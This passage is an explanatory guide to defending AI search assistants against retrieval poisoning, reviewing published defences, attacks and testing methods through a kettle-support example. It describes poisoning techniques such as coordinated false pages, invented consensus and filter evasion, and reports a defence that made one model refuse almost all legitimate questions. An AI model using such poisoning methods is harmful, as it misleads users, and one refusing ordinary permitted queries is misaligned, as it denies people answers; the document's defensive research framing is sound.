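| Three planted pages, one vote per owner, the reseller using three false names | 3 | 3 |

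When the system knows who owns each page and counts votes by owner, the reseller gains nothing by planting more pages. But if he registers his three pages under different names, counting by owner is worse than counting by page, because he keeps three votes while Tarnwick, which openly owns two pages, drops to one. A stricter rule could give all pages with unverified owners one vote between them. That would limit the reseller to one vote again, but honest hobbyists who registered their sites through a privacy service would have to share that vote with him.

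Agreement among pages is strong evidence only when they reached their answers independently. If three unrelated shops' pages each get a warranty wrong one time in ten, all three will make the same mistake at most once in a thousand. If one person wrote all three pages, the second and third add no evidence beyond the first.

### RobustRAG: answering from each page alone

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of vote into a defence called RobustRAG. In the basic version of RobustRAG, the model answers from one page at a time and may reply that it doesn't know. A planted page can then corrupt only the answer drawn from it, even if it contains instructions to ignore every other page.

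For multiple-choice questions, the system counts the answers, and Xiang and colleagues prove when an attacker can't change the result. Suppose the attacker gets $k'$ pages into the results, pushing out the $k'$ lowest-ranked honest ones. If the leading answer among the remaining honest pages is more than $k'$ votes ahead of the next, it wins regardless of what the planted pages contain or where they rank. In the kettle example, the honest pages vote four to zero, so the guarantee holds against three planted pages but not four.

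An operator can apply this rule only by knowing which pages are honest. With four votes against three, either side could be planted. If up to three pages may be planted, the winner needs a lead of at least four votes for the operator to be sure that the honest pages in the results favour it.

Free text is harder to count, because "two years" and "a 24-month guarantee" are the same answer. RobustRAG has two methods for it:

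- With *keyword aggregation*, the system extracts the keywords from each page's answer, counts each keyword once per page and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing any pages.
- With *decoding aggregation*, the model writes one answer word by word. At each step the system adds up the probabilities that the separate pages give to each possible next word. No page can add more than 1 to a word's total. In long answers, if no word has a clear lead, the system uses the word the model would have chosen without any pages.

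However, the keyword method can keep a keyword that most answers don't contain. For short answers, a keyword survives if it appears in at least three answers or 20% of them, whichever is fewer. In the kettle example, seven pages give an answer, so the threshold is 1.4 and both warranty periods survive. The model receives the keywords in alphabetical order without their counts, so its input doesn't show that "two years" had more support. If only five pages give an answer, a single planted page can get its keyword onto the list.

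Xiang and colleagues mainly tested one planted page among ten. They took 100 questions from each question-answering set and used real pages from Google Search. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, Mistral-7B with the keyword defence answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% without the defence. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the defended model's answer would stay correct whatever a single planted page contained. On Natural Questions, the defended model answered 61% correctly when there was no attack, and they could prove the same guarantee for 26%.

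These certified percentages are lower bounds on accuracy, and actual attacks did much less damage than the bounds allow. Under the *PoisonedRAG* attack, the defended model still answered 72% of the news questions correctly, and the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%. But the proof requires knowing the clean pages and the correct answer, so researchers can calculate certified accuracy on a test set, but an operator can't certify answers to customers' live questions.

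The guarantee weakens as the number of planted pages grows, and disappears when half the pages are planted. The defence also makes long answers worse. On a test of writing short biographies, Mistral's score out of 100 fell from 78.4 to 64.8 with keywords and to 71.2 with the better of two decoding versions. Xiang and colleagues did not address questions that require facts from several pages, which they left for later work. For example, if one page gives the K2's warranty in Britain and another explains which country's terms apply to a kettle bought abroad, neither page alone answers the customer's question.

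### ReliabilityRAG: the largest set of pages that agree

RobustRAG ignores search rankings because attackers can manipulate them. Three of its researchers later helped to build a defence that relies on rankings, described in *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025). Shen, Imana and colleagues argue that search engine developers have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation, so an attacker will find it harder to get a page to the top of the results than to the bottom.

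The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each page separately, and the system drops pages that give no answer.
2. A smaller language model compares every pair of answers and judges whether they contradict each other. Ten answers make 45 pairs.
3. The system finds the largest set of pages in which no two answers contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked pages.
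4. The main model reads the chosen pages in full and writes the answer.

In the kettle example, the four honest pages form the largest set. If the reseller adds a fourth page, the two sets tie, and the one with the highest-ranked page wins.

This method loses little accuracy because the model writes from whole pages instead of keywords. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini with ten pages, one of which contained planted instructions. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false statements.

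| Defence | Natural Questions: no attack | Top page planted | Last page planted | Biographies: no attack | Top page planted | Last page planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41% | 81 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79 |

#### The conditions of the guarantee

If the contradiction test never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the pages are planted, the method selects exactly the honest pages. Shen and colleagues also prove a result for a test that does make mistakes. Suppose the system has $k$ pages, of which $k'$ are planted and $m = k - k'$ are honest. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the highest chance that the test finds a contradiction between two honest answers, and $\epsilon_2$ the highest chance that it misses one between an honest answer and a planted one. The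 theorem requires

$$k' \le \frac{k}{5}, \qquad \epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

for some constants $0 < \mu < \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $0 < \delta < 1$, where $e \approx 2.718$. The proof also assumes that the test's errors are independent of each other. Then, for a large enough $k$, the chance that a planted page gets into the selected set shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.

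These conditions are strict. With ten pages, at most two can be planted, so the guarantee doesn't cover the kettle example. The guarantee allows the test to wrongly find a contradiction in at most about 6% of honest pairs, and at that rate the test can miss at most about 14% of contradictions. With 20 pages, the limit for honest pairs falls to about 3%. The contradiction model is right about 91% of the time on an ordinary benchmark and 70% of the time on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures give little confidence that the conditions hold, although they aren't the same quantities as $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. The theorem also doesn't specify how large $k$ has to be.

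The method also assumes that honest pages agree with each other and that planted ones contradict them. This is reasonable for a warranty period but doubtful for recommendations, because a page that praises an invented restaurant in Detroit doesn't contradict one that praises a real restaurant. Shen and colleagues argue that an attack is only worth carrying out if it produces a different answer from the honest pages, but a different recommendation isn't necessarily a contradiction. They tested factual questions and biographies, not recommendations.

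#### How much of the protection comes from rank

Checking every possible set of pages takes too long when there are many pages, so for 50 pages the system draws 20 random samples of two pages each. Each page is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. The system answers from each sample and looks for the largest set of answers that agree.

With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, this version scored 68.6% both with no attack and with the planted page in 50th place, but 60.8% with the planted page in first place. Position matters because the weights give the top page about 10% of the draws and the 50th about 0.06%, so in roughly 98 cases out of 100 the system never reads the 50th page.

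Shen and colleagues report that accuracy held up reasonably well with up to 40% of the 50 pages corrupted. This result is limited because they corrupted the lowest-ranked pages, and the bottom 20 together get less than 4% of the draws.

An operator should therefore favour high-ranked pages only if attackers have trouble reaching the top of the results. An attack like WARP alters pages that already rank well, so this method would draw the altered pages more often.

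### TrustRAG: removing similar texts, then asking the model

RobustRAG loses its protection when planted pages outnumber legitimate ones. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage defence designed to handle that case as well.

TrustRAG's first stage looks for texts that are too similar, because an attacker who generates five texts to support one false answer tends to produce five similar texts. It turns each retrieved text into a vector and uses K-means clustering to divide the vectors into two groups, so that each vector is close to the average of its group. If a group is tightly packed, TrustRAG treats it as suspicious and checks how many words its texts share in the same order before removing it. This check keeps it from discarding legitimate texts that were grouped with a single planted one.

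In the second stage, the model writes down what it learned in training about the question. It then compares this with the remaining texts, groups consistent information and discards whatever looks false or irrelevant. Finally, it answers from its training or from the texts, whichever it rates as more reliable.

TrustRAG has no formal guarantee. Each pair of figures in the table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, then the attack success rate, on Natural Questions under the *PoisonedRAG* attack.

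| Defence | No attack | One planted text | Highest poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 26% / 73% | 2% / 98% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 61% | 51% / 27% | 11% / 83% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 65% | 43% / 50% | 67% / 6% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 82% | 82% / 9% | 83% / 2% |

The clustering stage works well when an attacker plants many texts, but half of the attacks still succeed when the attacker plants only one. It also lowers accuracy by six percentage points when nobody is attacking, because it removes some legitimate texts. Tarnwick would probably have this problem, since its warranty page, manual and product page repeat the same sentences. In these tests, the second stage makes up for both weaknesses.

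The full defence needs three calls to the model per question and takes a little over twice as long as an undefended system. Zhou and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 11 to 12 times as long as an undefended system, while Xiang and colleagues had earlier found that it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. RobustRAG's calls for each page can run in parallel, so the results may differ because the teams ran these calls differently. Operators should time such a defence on their own hardware.

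### Where the model's own knowledge helps

At the highest poison rate, which the paper gives as 100%, TrustRAG still answered 83% of the questions correctly. If every retrieved text was planted, the correct answers must have come from the model's own knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B could answer 70% of these questions without any texts, which makes much of the score unsurprising. On HotpotQA, however, TrustRAG scored 67% at the same poison rate, while the model alone scored only 38%. This gap may exist because asking the model to write down what it knows draws out more than a direct question does, or because some of the retrieved texts were not planted.

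All three TrustRAG question sets date from 2018 or 2019, long before its models were trained. Without retrieval, the models correctly answered 70% to 76% of the questions in Natural Questions and 70% to 80% of those in MS MARCO. The results may not carry over to questions the model can't answer from memory. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on recent news, Mistral-7B answered 8% of the questions correctly without retrieval and Llama-2-7B answered 2%.

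Using the model's own knowledge can lower accuracy on recent topics. Shen and colleagues tested AstuteRAG, an earlier defence that also combines the model's knowledge with retrieved pages. With ten retrieved pages and no attack, it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on recent news from 64% to 43% but left its accuracy on Natural Questions at 56%. GPT-4o-mini lost 17 points on the news questions and about eight on Natural Questions, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost nothing.

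For Tarnwick, the model's training is useful when a page says that descaling requires bleach, because the training data includes a lot about cleaning kettles. It doesn't help with the K2's warranty if the data never mentioned the K2. If Tarnwick shortened the warranty last month, the training could do harm, because a model trained on the old terms may reject the correct page and accept an outdated one. The same applies to a support number that has changed. When Russian media invented the Danish instructor Jepp Hansen, a model's training data could not have included facts about his life to compare with the story of his death.

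A model that knows nothing about a subject can at least admit it, and the system can then fall back on its publisher rules.

### One attacker who writes in many styles

TrustRAG's first stage depends on the attacker's texts being similar to one another. Shen and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic because attackers will try to make their pages resemble honest ones. But when Zhou and colleagues tested attack texts with varied style and reasoning, using Mistral-Nemo-12B, the attack success rate stayed between 1% and 9%.

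*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) describes a stronger test, in which the attacker plans the pages as a set. Each page gives a different reason for the same false answer, in a different style, and a program checks that the pages don't share too much wording. Another page casts doubt on the kind of evidence that supports the correct answer, without stating that answer, and reports that a later check favoured the false one.

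They tested the attack on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using the complete Wikipedia collections, with three models and eight defences, including the three described above. The attack matched or beat earlier ones in most combinations, and its largest gains were against defences that rely on clustering or on conflicts between texts. The attacker got no feedback from the defences while writing the pages, so a real attacker who could try several versions might do better.

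This result undermines the use of varied wording as a sign of independence. In a minute, a language model can write a shop's description, a repairer's anecdote and a customer's complaint that all give the same warranty period, and a reader who finds them will assume they come from three sources. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes another consensus defence, makes a related argument against filters that examine only a document's surface text. It calls that text "exactly the space the attacker controls".

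### A false consensus inside one page

An attacker can create the appearance of wide agreement with a single page. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that plants one such page per question. The page acknowledges the accepted answer, describes an invented event that supposedly made it obsolete, and claims that institutions (15 by default) now endorse the false answer. For the kettle, such a page might invent a change in consumer law and a list of trade bodies that confirmed the new five-year warranty.

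The experiment, also from September 2026, used four small models and 100 questions from each of three sets:

| Question set | Honest texts in the collection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 74–80% |
| MS MARCO | 9,139 | 61–63% |

The collections were tiny, and each also contained the 100 planted pages, which made up nearly half of everything the system could retrieve on Natural Questions. The high rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the system would find such a page among millions of others.

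The MS MARCO result is more informative about what happens after retrieval. The system retrieved at least one planted page for 66% of the questions and gave the false answer for 61–63%. An attack presumably succeeds only if the system retrieves the page written for that question, so the models must have given the false answer more than 90% of the time when they read that page.

It is less clear that the attack succeeded because of the false consensus. Varying the number of institutions from five to 25 made little difference, and Lu and colleagues didn't report a version with none, so the invented event may account for most of the effect. The results also vary between runs. With Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, the success rate was 88% in the main test and 71% in a later test with apparently the same settings. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's advantage over the best earlier attack,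 which never exceeded 11 points.

Lu and colleagues tested no defences. In principle, a page-by-page vote should limit the damage, because a page that names 15 institutions still gets only one vote, and the four legitimate warranty pages would outvote it. TrustRAG looks more vulnerable, because a single page can pass the clustering stage and the invented event gives the model a reason to treat its own knowledge as out of date. A genuine change of terms would look much the same, so the model can't tell from the text alone whether the claim is true. The system could instead look for the claim on each named institution's own site, and give that institution's endorsement no weight if the claim isn't there.

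### Newer defences and the missing web test

In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) combine clustering, a filter for the typical structure of planted texts, and a consistency check by a language model. They tested this defense against an attacker who knew the design and paraphrased the planted texts to get past the structural filter. Adding the consistency check cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy on clean questions by 18 points. It also added about 16 to 19 seconds per question, longer than most customers would wait.

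Other results are more limited. *RAGuard* (2026) presents a two-layer defence but lists testing against attacks such as *PoisonedRAG* as its most important next step. Its own planted texts almost never succeeded when the system used BM25, a standard keyword search, even with no defence. This suggests that running a keyword search alongside the vector search might stop some attacks, though probably not those that repeat the customer's question word for word. *GuardRAG* (October 2026) is another defence that works after retrieval.

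A search found no 2026 defences tested on live web search, with one possible exception. Bin Munir and colleagues measured their defence's delay "under live retrieval", but this may only mean that the system searched its collection during the test. RobustRAG's older experiment came fairly close because it used real Google results, but the researchers inserted the planted page themselves, so the attacker never had to compete for a place in the results.

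### Votes in the support assistant

Tarnwick shouldn't hold a vote on its support number, because even a hundred pages that agree on a different one should have no effect.

Warranty questions suit this method better. The assistant can answer from each fetched page separately, count one vote per known owner, and give all pages with unknown owners one shared vote. In the kettle example, "two years" wins by three votes to one. If the lead is below a set minimum, the assistant can show only Tarnwick's own terms or pass the customer to a person. A high minimum is safer but will often leave the assistant without an answer, because few questions have four or more good pages.

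Generating a separate answer from each page can also improve citations. If the assistant cites only pages that produced the winning answer on their own, it won't credit that answer to a magazine that never mentions a warranty. The team should save the losing answers too, because three unfamiliar sites that suddenly agree on "five years" are worth investigating even when they lose the vote.

With 5,000 warranty questions a month and ten pages per question, the assistant would make 50,000 extra short calls to the model. That may be worth paying for, but the 10,000 monthly questions about descaling would need twice as many calls to prevent much smaller losses. A vote may not help with questions about the safety of a discontinued kettle, because if only one page answers the question, its answer wins even if someone planted the page.

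## Testing the policy against an attacker who knows it

Suppose Tarnwick's team has settled on a source-selection policy. The assistant takes support phone numbers only from pages that staff edit, decides warranty questions by a vote among owners, and allows some forum posts in answers about descaling. A scammer can work out most of this by asking the assistant questions and looking at what it cites. The team therefore has to test the policy on pages written to evade it, as well as on those already tried.

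The team should fix its pass marks before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the policy achieves. The acceptance test has five parts:

| Part | What the team runs | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | Customers' real questions, with nothing planted | Fewer correct answers or more refusals than without the policy |
| Fixed attacks | The false forum number, the outside page and the cloned support site | False claims in more answers than the pass mark allows |
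| Rewritten attacks | New pages from a tester who has read the policy and sees every result | The same |
| Harmless look-alikes | Honest pages that resemble attacks | The policy drops them, or answers get worse |
| Repetition | Everything again after a change of model, search provider, instructions or policy | A part that used to pass now fails |

The test should run each attack question in four versions, with and without the planted page, each with the policy on and off, and keep everything else the same. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) used this design to retest published defences. It counted the attacks that a defence prevented, $P$, and those it introduced, $J$, where the attacker's answer appeared only with the defence on. The net improvement is $N = P - J$.

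On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted text each, 60 answers contained the attacker's answer when no defence was used. An adapted version of TrustRAG removed it from 20 of those answers but introduced it into 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would make the defence appear to stop a third of them.

That count was also misleading, because it came from searching the answers for the attacker's words. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed answers, they confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only six of the 20 introductions. In the other 14, the defended model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. A judge model checking for endorsement measured attack success at 35% without the defence and 11% with it, and left about ten answers undecided in each case. Tarnwick can search for a false number automatically, but a person then has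 to read the matches, because a warning about a scam number also contains the number.

The team needs its own clean baseline because published ones conflict. In TrustRAG's own tests, the full defence raised accuracy when there was no attack. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that TrustRAG generally stopped attacks but often left accuracy more than 20% below that of an ordinary system with no attack.

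### Harmless pages that look like attacks

Honest publishers and attackers use the same GEO techniques. If a test contains only plain honest pages and optimized false ones, a filter can score well by flagging optimization, and in use it will then block honest publishers who also optimize their pages.

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) separates the effect of a falsehood from that of GEO by comparing two versions of the same page. The researchers started from 1,000 search questions, each with five pages from Google's top results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one of the five pages in two ways, and the other four stayed the same. Both versions use the same GEO techniques, but the harmless one keeps every fact, while the distorting one adds a false claim with invented support. The two versions both passed an automatic quality check for 250 questions, and the researchers removed three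 of those by hand, leaving 247.

Three open-weight models answered the questions: Gemma-4-31B, Qwen-3.5-35B and Llama-4-Scout. A judge model gave an attack one point if the answer asserted the false claim outright, and half a point if the answer hedged or also gave the truth. With no defence, attacks scored 55.7% on average, but only 32% succeeded fully, while another 47% succeeded partially.

Zheng and colleagues tested three ready-made defences. IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard 3 remove retrieved passages that they classify as unsafe. Nvidia's NeMo Self-Check prompts the model to check whether the passages support its draft, and replaces the draft with a refusal if they don't. The researchers also trained their own filter, C-GEO Guard, to recognize distorting rewrites.

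| Defence | Attack success | Wrongly blocked: original pages / harmless rewrites | Answer quality under attack (1–5) | Change in accuracy with no attack, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | – | 4.49 | – |
| Granite Guardian | 54.0% | 0.43% / 0.29% of passages | 4.37 | −0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 0.65% / 0.47% of passages | 4.38 | +0.1 |
| NeMo, Gemma and Qwen | 51.1% | 5.7% / 5.0% of answers | 4.51 | −3.8 |
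| NeMo, Llama-4 | 0.4% | 98.4% / 98.4% of answers | Not stated | −81.1 |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 2.30% / 2.16% of passages | 4.48 | +0.2 |

Granite Guardian and Llama Guard check for unsafe content, which a calmly worded article with one false fact does not contain. NeMo's check can pass the false claim because the planted page supports it.

On Llama-4, NeMo refused nearly everything, including clean questions, and accuracy on the original pages fell from 82.4% to 1.8%. In a test that contained only attacks, NeMo would have looked very successful. Zheng and colleagues left the Llama-4 result out of NeMo's average.

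They also report that Granite Guardian made Llama-4 more vulnerable, with the attack score rising on 74 questions and falling on 57. They attribute this to the filter removing honest passages that contradicted the false claim. That can explain only a few of the 131 changes, because Granite Guardian blocked just 0.61% of about 2,780 passages in the attack condition, or about 17, and so changed the evidence for at most about 17 questions. The other scores probably changed because the model or the judge gave a different result the second time. Tarnwick should therefore run the unprotected assistant twice on the same questions, and not credit the policy with any change smaller than the difference between those two runs.

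The C-GEO Guard filter reduced attack success by 47% when the same model had written the training and test pages from the same instructions. When GPT-5.5 wrote the test pages from new instructions, the reduction was 32%. Zheng and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the filter.

The benchmark would need changes before it could test a policy based on publishers. When the original page came from a site such as Wikipedia or a government domain, the researchers gave the distorting version an address that resembled a blog or review site. They don't describe doing the same for the harmless version, so such a policy might separate the two versions by address alone.

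Researchers also disagree about what counts as harmless. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) treats a page as an attack if someone has rewritten it to win citations for a malicious purpose, even when every fact stays the same. Its defence, GEO Defender, cut the share of answers that drew on such a page from 50.3% to 6.2%. Counter-GEO-Bench uses pages like these as harmless controls and counts blocking them as an error. Tarnwick wants AI systems to cite its own pages, so it should object to falsehood rather than optimization.

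Its look-alikes could include:

- a genuine notice that the old warranty terms are out of date
- Tarnwick's own manual, product page and warranty page, which overlap (*GuardRAG* lists the removal of closely agreeing harmless documents as one of its own limitations)
- a small repairer's accurate page with headings and statistics written to attract citations
- a forum post that quotes a scam number to warn other customers.

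### One bad page among the search results

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Generative Search Engine on Adversarial Factoid Questions*, had people judge how Bing Chat, PerplexityAI and YouChat handled misleading factual questions. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, instead ask innocent questions and put the deception in the search results, which is closer to Tarnwick's problem.

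SafeSearch has 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, hidden instructions, advertising, bias and harmful output. A program adds one unreliable page after five real search results, but only in the agent's first search, so that later searches can correct it. Dong and colleagues tested 17 models in September and November 2025.

GPT-4.1-mini gave an unsafe answer in 90.5% of runs when it received the results of a single search. The rate was 77.8% when the model could choose to search up to three times, and 57.4% when it worked as a deep-research agent. The lowest rate for any combination of model and setup was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it chose its own searches. Of the five risks, misinformation led to unsafe answers most often on average.

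These rates measure how easily a bad page misleads an agent once the page has reached it, and Dong and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in real use. They kept a test case only if its bad page had misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, so the test cases favor pages that work. But they didn't tailor the pages to any particular agent.

User ratings probably won't reveal the problem. When agents chose their own searches, a judge model scored the helpfulness of their answers at 92.2 out of 100 with the bad page and 91.4 without it.

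In SafeSearch, adding a warning about unreliable pages to the model's instructions was largely ineffective. A separate filter roughly halved attack success, although it caught only 44% of the bad pages. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence raised endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA.

A warning can also make the model use unaltered pages less. Li and colleagues measured GPT-5.5's use of these pages as a percentage of its use of evidence when there was no attack. With a fixed warning, attack success fell from 45% to 36%, but use of the unaltered pages also fell, from 90% to 72%. Part of the apparent protection came from the model relying less on all its sources.

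### Attacks rewritten against the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack to beat it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe a loop in which the attacker proposes a text, tries it on the defended system, and uses the result to write a better one. Either a person or a program can carry out these steps.

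Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences in this way, most of them with success rates above 90%, although most had originally reported rates near zero. Two of the defences held the success rate of a standard set of attacks to as little as 1%, but an adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring. The method carries over to pages that simply state something false, but the percentages don't, because all 12 defences were against jailbreaks or hidden instructions.

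In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) broke their own RAG defence by adapting the attack to it. The defence screens each document on arrival, ranks retrieved documents by trust, and compares answers from three companies' models. Against the original *PoisonedRAG* texts on Natural Questions, it cut attack success from 79% to 1%. The researchers then removed the copied question from each planted text and gave the document a plausible title, but kept the false claim. All 500 documents passed the arrival screening, and attack success was 62%, slightly higher than the 56% with no defence.

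The later layers didn't make up for the first because all three models read the same poisoned passages. In one test, their agreement reached 0.96, where 1 is complete agreement, while attack success was close to 99%. Tarnwick's warranty vote avoids this particular failure because each answer comes from a single page.

The copied question affects other evaluations too. *PoisonedRAG*'s code puts the target question at the start of every planted text, so a filter can score well by recognizing the question. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) deleted the question from the original planted texts and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93% of them, but the share missed by one filter (one of two defences called RAGuard) rose from 19% to 76%. Of the 21 published defence evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym then examined, at least eight used planted texts that contained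 the question, and another five used texts with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repeated text.

Some defences do hold up. Shen and colleagues designed an attack against ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check. The system selected the planted page more often but answered no less accurately. They explain that a page that avoids contradicting the legitimate pages also does less damage. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) presents another defence, RAGDefender, which kept attack success at 12% when the attacker swapped in synonyms and 8% when the attacker rephrased whole sentences, compared with 73% and 79% for RobustRAG. RobustRAG may have failed because of the number of planted texts rather than their wording, since it loses its protection when they form a majority.

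In both cases the people who built the defence also designed the attack, and they had little reason to keep trying until an attack succeeded. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, concludes that adaptive attackers routinely defeat defences that had appeared to work. CiteShade's adaptive attacker did so by copying one sentence from the trusted page.

Tarnwick should therefore have someone who didn't write the policy test it, and give that tester a copy of the rules, a fixed budget and the result of every attempt. The tester might spread a false warranty across three pages with different registered owners to win the vote, or look for an old staff-edited page with a support number that Tarnwick has given up. The tester should also vary the number of planted pages, because a detector in Dahal and Xiong's tests stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks with one planted text per question,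 but none with five.

After the team fixes a weakness, the tester should write new attacks, because rerunning the old ones would only confirm that the policy now catches them.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the pages the assistant fetches is poisoned. A filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 pages, 100 are poisoned and the filter flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless pages, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are right is

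$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%$$

If half the pages in a test set were poisoned, 95% of the same filter's alarms would be correct. Published precision (the share of alarms that are correct) therefore depends on the share of poisoned pages in the test set. C-GEO Guard's precision was 92% on the set that Zheng and colleagues used to choose its threshold. If 1 in 1,000 passages were poisoned, and recall stayed at 64.6% and the false-positive rate at 2.6%, its precision would be about 2.4%.

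A filter with a precision of 1.8% can still be worth running if it drops pages automatically. In the example, it lets through 10 poisoned pages and 94,905 harmless ones, so the poisoned share falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. However, with ten pages per question, it will remove at least one harmless page for about 40% of questions. Losing a page hardly matters when there are twenty good ones, but it matters a lot when that page was the only good one. If staff had to review the flagged pages instead, they would read more than 50 harmless pages for every poisoned one.

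The false-positive rate has to be measured on Tarnwick's own pages. Twelve of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym examined don't report this rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice. When Kumar and Sahaym ran a defence with a target rate of 1% on their own four collections, the actual rate was 10.3%.

### What a test with no successes proves

Suppose the tester runs 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

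$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

If no attack succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attacks, so the team would need about 3,000 attacks without a success to get the limit down to 0.1%. Tarnwick put the amount at stake in contact questions at $600,000 a month, so a 1% success rate would cost $6,000 a month for as long as such a page stayed online.

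The attacks must also be independent. If the tester writes ten pages and runs each one 30 times, and each page either always works or never does, the team has effectively run only ten trials. If none of the ten succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%.

Even the 1% applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. A scammer can also keep trying new pages. If 1% of possible pages work, a scammer who tries 100 different ones has a 63% chance that at least one will. The team should therefore report separately how many attempts the tester needed to succeed once.

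### Policies that only look safe

Most failures show up only when several measurements are compared. The table gives invented results for six versions of the assistant, as percentages of runs of the support-number question. The last two columns come from the fixed attack.

| Version | False number, fixed attack | False number, rewritten attack | Right number, no attack | Cited the forum post for the false number | Credited the false number to another page |
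|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 24% | 24% | 95% | 21% | 1% |
| Sound policy | 1% | 2% | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| Refuses nearly everything | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops showing citations | 24% | 24% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Launders the citation | 24% | 24% | 95% | 2% | 20% |
| Recognizes only the old attack | 1% | 23% | 95% | 1% | 0% |

A team that tracked only citations to the forum post would approve all five policies. Two still give out the false number as often as before, and customers of the fourth policy can no longer see where the number came from. A team that tested only the fixed attack would reject those two but accept the policy that refuses and the one that has learned the old attack.

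When refusing is the right response to some questions, such as one about a discontinued kettle that no reliable page covers, the results need a separate column for refusals. The team should mark in advance which questions have a good answer and count refusals only on those.

Other failures need further measurements. If the policy discards honest pages, the log will contain correct pages that the search found but the model never received, and accuracy may fall first on questions with few sources. If it blocks pages merely for being optimized, results on the clean baseline may look fine even though the policy removes the harmless look-alikes. A low attack success rate may also mean that the search never fetched the planted page, so the policy wasn't tested. The team can check this in the results for fetching, the first step in the chain that ends with citing.

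### Finding and correcting a poisoned citation

Some attack will eventually get through, and the team can investigate it only with records made at the time. For each answer, the assistant should save:

- the customer's question, the search queries that the assistant wrote from it, and the time
- every retrieved page as the model received it, with its address and any redirects
- each page's rank, and the rule that let it in or kept it out
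- the versions of the model, the search provider's service, the instructions and the policy
- the answer and its citations as the customer saw them.

The team can use the reason for selection to identify which rule to change. Customers type names and order numbers into their questions, so Tarnwick should restrict access to the log and delete its entries after a set period.

The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) treats tracing a bad answer back to its source as a separate stage of defence, after retrieval, reranking and generation. Mohanty and colleagues describe one tracing method, RAGForensics, as a supplement to blocking attacks in real time.

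When the team confirms that a citation leads to a poisoned page, it should take four steps.

1. **Remove the page.** Staff block it for every question, along with any copies in the index, in stored summaries and in saved answers, and keep one copy as evidence. They also report it to the site's owner and the search provider, without waiting for either to act.
2. **Find the affected answers.** Suppose the false forum post was online for five days. At 2,000 contact questions a month, customers asked about 333 in that time. If 24% of the answers gave the false number and 21% cited the post for it, about 80 customers got the number, but a search for the citation would find only 70 of them. Staff should search the log for the number itself, and also for every answer whose model received the page, in case it passed on some other false claim.
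3. **Correct them.** Tarnwick contacts the customers it can reach, gives them the right number and tells them what to do if they have already paid or read out their card details. For people who asked anonymously, it can post a notice on the support page and have the assistant mention the scam for a while.
4. **Retest.** The team reruns the affected questions, then the clean baseline and the look-alikes, because a hasty block may have removed honest pages as well. The poisoned page joins the fixed attacks, and the tester tries to rewrite it so that it gets past the new rule. If removing it has left a question with no good source, Tarnwick should publish one.
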